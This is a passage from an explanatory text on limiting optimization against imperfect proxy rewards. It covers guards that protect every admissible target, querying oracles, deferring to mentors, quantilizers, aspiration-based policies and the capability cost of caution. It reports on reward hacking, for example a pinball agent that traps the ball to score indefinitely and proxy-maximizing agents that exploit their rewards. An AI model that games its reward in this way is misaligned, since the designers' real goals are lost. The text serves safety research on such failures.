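The guard is therefore most limiting where resources are already fully used. A badly run school may be able to improve its teaching in every subject at once, but a well-run school with a full timetable can give one subject more time only by taking it from another. Random background changes can make the guard less strict, but only for targets that depend on a large, uncertain total.

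### The expense of testing

Estimating the ratio of the new policy's visit counts to the baseline's can take a lot of data. Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimate's average error that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples.

Karwowski and colleagues designed, but did not implement, a method for projecting the proxy in large environments that needs less computation than the standard formula. It uses potential functions, which assign a number to each state. Rewarding an agent for expected changes in this number, with the usual discounting, does not change how policies compare. The projection removes exactly the part of the proxy that some potential function could have produced, so a learning algorithm could search for that part and subtract it.

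A designer who is uncertain about the angle has to choose a cautious limit and lose some additional reward. With an expensive but reliable way to judge the true reward, such as a panel of experts, the designer can estimate the angle directly and use a smaller safety margin.

### Asking when the targets disagree

The agent only needs to know enough about the target to settle the disagreement that blocks a valuable change. At (1.51, 4.1), it could ask whether a unit of x is worth at least 0.43 units of y. If the answer is yes, the optimum is no worse than the current point under any remaining target.

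Neth compares the value given up to find and maximize true utility with the value lost by maximizing the proxy. In this example, maximizing x ends 2.40 below the optimum, so an agent without the guard should give up at most 2.40 to learn the target. An agent that has already reached 5.61 under the guard should give up at most 1.03.

Rough answers also help. Suppose the designer can say only that a unit of y is worth at most k units of x. On the budget limit, giving up a small amount of y lets x increase by 2^y/2^x times that amount, so a small trade passes the test as long as this ratio is at least k. The table shows where an agent ends up if it starts at (1, 4.1) and raises x in small steps, testing each one.

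| Limit on the value of y, in units of x | Where the agent stops | Value if x and y matter equally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (1.51, 4.1) | 5.61 |
| 4 | (2, 4) | 6.00 |
| 3 | (2.32, 3.91) | 6.23 |
| 2 | (2.74, 3.74) | 6.47 |
| 1 | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 |

An agent that knows only that y is at most four times as valuable as x recovers more than a third of the value lost to the guard. With a limit of 2, the agent could also go straight to the optimum in one step, because the large early gains in x make up for the smaller later ones.

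Karwowski and colleagues suggest a procedure in which the agent asks for more information each time it stops. The agent begins with a random policy, a random proxy and a 90° limit on the angle between the proxy and the target. When its next step would fail the angle test, it consults an oracle, which returns a better proxy and a smaller limit. It repeats this until a step passes, then moves in that direction until it meets a boundary.

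The agent needs only finitely many answers. Every direction it can take is a projection of the proxy onto one of the boundary's finitely many parts. Once the proxy is close enough to the target, all of these directions improve the target, so the agent needs no more answers.

This procedure keeps the full guarantee as long as no answer wrongly excludes the true target.

### Deferring to a mentor

People may find it easier to show what they would do than to answer questions about their values. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that sometimes lets a mentor choose its action. The mentor can be a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent is uncertain about how the world works, including which rewards its actions will bring, so it assigns a probability to each of many world-models.

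At each step, the agent selects world-models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds β. It then finds the policy with the best worst-case reward across those models. Suppose four models have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. A familiar plan earns a reward of 0.5 in all of them, and a new plan earns 0.9 in the first two and 0.1 in the third. With β = 0.9, the agent selects three models and chooses the familiar plan. With β = 0.75, it selects only two and chooses the new one.

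The agent decides whether to defer to the mentor by sampling one world-model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities. It calculates how well the mentor would do under these models and defers if the result exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the mentor would get 0.9, the agent's worst case is 0.5, and the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the agent defers 20% of the time. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is zero.

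Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero. They also prove that a high enough β makes the agent very unlikely to cause an event that has never happened before. The designers don't have to describe the event, but it must belong to a class they allowed for when choosing the world-models. Intuitively, the agent's observations don't rule out models in which an unprecedented event ends badly, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent still takes those models into account.

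Unlike the guard's guarantee, this one doesn't protect each target from loss at every step. It also no longer covers an event once the mentor has caused it, and it requires the true world to be among the models. The calculations are intractable in general. Cohen and Hutter also cite an earlier experimental finding that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) examine how much help an agent needs from a mentor when some mistakes are irreparable. They measure success by the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. Even a 99.9% chance of safety in each round leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. They prove that in general an algorithm must either keep asking the mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an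 agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, their algorithm asks less and less often, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic approach, in which the agent acts alone in states close to those where it has already asked a relevant question, and asks a mentor for help elsewhere. The agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does, so it inherits the mentor's mistakes.

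### Known features, small losses and dissenting targets

A designer can also make an agent less cautious without asking anyone, by testing improvements against fewer targets. Liu and colleagues trained some of their agents only against weighted sums of known features, to avoid excessive caution about implausible targets. Their tests with the true reward's features showed that this leaves agents unprotected against targets that depend on anything else.

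The designer can also let each target fall slightly. If y may drop by 0.1 from (1.51, 4.1), the agent can reach (2, 4), which raises the total from 5.61 to 6. But if the agent gets a new allowance of 0.1 at every step, y reaches zero after 41 steps and the agent ends at (4.25, 0), just as it would with no guard. The designer should therefore set one allowance for the whole run and measure it from the original baseline. The guarantee then becomes a limit on the total loss under each target.

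The designer might instead accept a change that harms only a few targets. With ten independent targets, a random change harms at most one with probability 11 in 1,024, so allowing one harmed target makes a change 11 times as likely to pass. But the guard then places no limit on the loss under that target, and each change can harm a different one. If ten changes each lower a different target by 20 and raise the other nine by 1, every target ends up 11 below where it started.

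It is safer to decide in advance which targets to ignore and never change that choice. If the ignored targets have a combined probability of 5%, the original guarantee holds with 95% probability. The parameter β in Cohen and Hutter's agent does something similar for world-models, although that agent updates its set of models as it learns.

### Quantilizers

Quantilizers limit optimization without using a list of targets. Jessica Taylor proposed them while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes them as a compromise between a human and an agent that maximizes expected utility. A quantilizer starts with a baseline distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by the proxy, then picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their baseline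 probabilities.

No action can then be more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the baseline. If each action does some hidden amount of harm that is never negative, the expected harm can be at most 1/q times the baseline's. For example, if the baseline causes an accident once in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most one in 1,000. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know what the accident might be. A quantilizer also never takes an action that the baseline would never take.

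However, a quantilizer can be worse than the baseline. If the baseline's expected hidden cost is k, the quantilizer's can be as high as k/q, an increase of k(1/q − 1). With q = 0.1, the quantilizer is certain to improve on the baseline only if the expected proxy score rises by at least 9k.

The correlation test used for best-of-n sampling shows when a quantilizer would pass the guard. The quantilizer's χ² divergence is at most 1/q − 1. The table assumes the baseline's proxy scores are normally distributed.

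| Fraction q | Most that any action's probability can multiply | Proxy gain, in standard deviations | Lowest correlation at which no target falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.67 | 0.96 |

Picking the best of 16 responses gives about the same proxy gain as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, and it passes at a slightly lower correlation of 0.76. But it can make the highest-scoring responses almost 16 times as likely, compared with 10 times for the quantilizer. Which method is safer depends on whether the designer is more confident about the correlation or about the baseline's hidden harms.

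Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, finds that quantilizers offer the best guarantee when the proxy can overstate true performance by any amount but understate it only by a limited amount. If only the overstatement has a limit, either maximizing the proxy or imitating the baseline gives a better guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation gives any guarantee.

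Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations. One was a pinball game in which an agent can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. In all three tasks, the agent that maximized the proxy exploited it and did worse on the true reward than the quantilizers. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation at making a simulated one-legged robot hop, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at pinball and at driving a car up a hill. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. It assumes exact knowledge of the baseline distribution, but these agents had to learn it from a limited number of demonstrations.

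According to MIRI, Taylor found that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. A quantilizer can make a single choice at most 1/q times as likely as under the baseline, but this factor compounds if the agent quantilizes each choice separately. With q = 0.1, a sequence of ten actions can become up to 10^10 times as likely. To keep the factor for the whole sequence at 10, the agent would have to choose from the top 79% at each step, which allows very little optimization. It could instead quantilize over complete plans, but then it needs a baseline distribution of plans.

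### Aiming for a set level of success

An agent can also avoid extreme behaviour by aiming for a particular result instead of the highest score. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) let the designer specify a set of acceptable expected totals for several measures. For example, the task might be to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

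With a single measure, the method works roughly as follows. Suppose two reference policies would buy 4 and 12 oranges on average. A target of 10 is achievable because it lies between them, three-quarters of the way from 4 to 12. After an action, the two policies might buy 2 and 6 more oranges from the new state, so the agent aims for 5 more, which is again three-quarters of the way. Keeping this relative position in every possible next state keeps the overall average at 10. With d measures, the method needs d + 1 reference policies and can aim for a region instead of a point.

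Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals fall within the acceptable set if the set is achievable and the model of the environment is correct. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, which is practical for many planning problems, but a language model would still have far too many states. Since many actions satisfy the goal, the agent can choose among them by additional safety criteria, such as preferring more conservative behaviour.

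A moderate goal alone doesn't protect a feature the designer left out. From (1, 4.1), an agent aiming for x = 2 could go to (2, 4), worth 6, or to (2, 0), worth 2. The guarantee also covers only averages, so an agent aiming for ten oranges might buy either none or twenty, with equal probability.

The designer can combine this method with the guard by defining the acceptable set as all results that are at least as good as the baseline under every admissible target. If the list of targets is finite and each target is a sum of per-step rewards, this set has the form that the algorithm requires. The agent then looks for a result in this set instead of maximizing the proxy. It gives up some of the proxy score but gains more freedom to apply other safety criteria.

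### How much capability cautious training has cost

When Laidlaw and colleagues tested the √χ² penalty, they also trained agents on the true reward, so their results give one estimate of how much improvement the caution gives up. Agents trained with the penalty achieved about 84% of the available gain over the baseline in the traffic task and 86% in the glucose task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. These figures are probably optimistic, since the researchers used the true reward to choose the size of the penalty.

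In the 2026 experiments by Liu and colleagues, the more cautious max-min agents gained 25–35% less true reward over the baseline than agents trained with the √χ² penalty in three of the five tasks. The penalty's setting again depended on the true reward. The max-min agents gained about 5% more in the glucose task and also did better in the pandemic task.

Liu and colleagues also evaluated the traffic and pandemic agents on 1,000 randomly drawn targets at each of several correlations with the proxy. The baseline had the lowest average reward at every correlation. The max-min agents had the highest average over a wide range of correlations, and their results varied least. Training for the worst case therefore doesn't always reduce average performance.

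The loss from early stopping depends on how harmful the proxy is. The average loss of 10% to 44% in Karwowski and colleagues' small environments includes many runs where the proxy was harmless. Among runs where the true reward fell after a peak, early stopping tended to lose reward when the drop was less than about 21% of the full range of true reward, and to gain reward when the drop was larger. That threshold comes from a fitted line, and the size of the drop explained only 23% of the variation. In separate tests on random environments, the average drop was below 3%, counting runs with no drop.

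In the five larger tasks, none of the trained agents had to pass the full guard. It would have rejected the max-min agents in all five, eliminating the entire gain.
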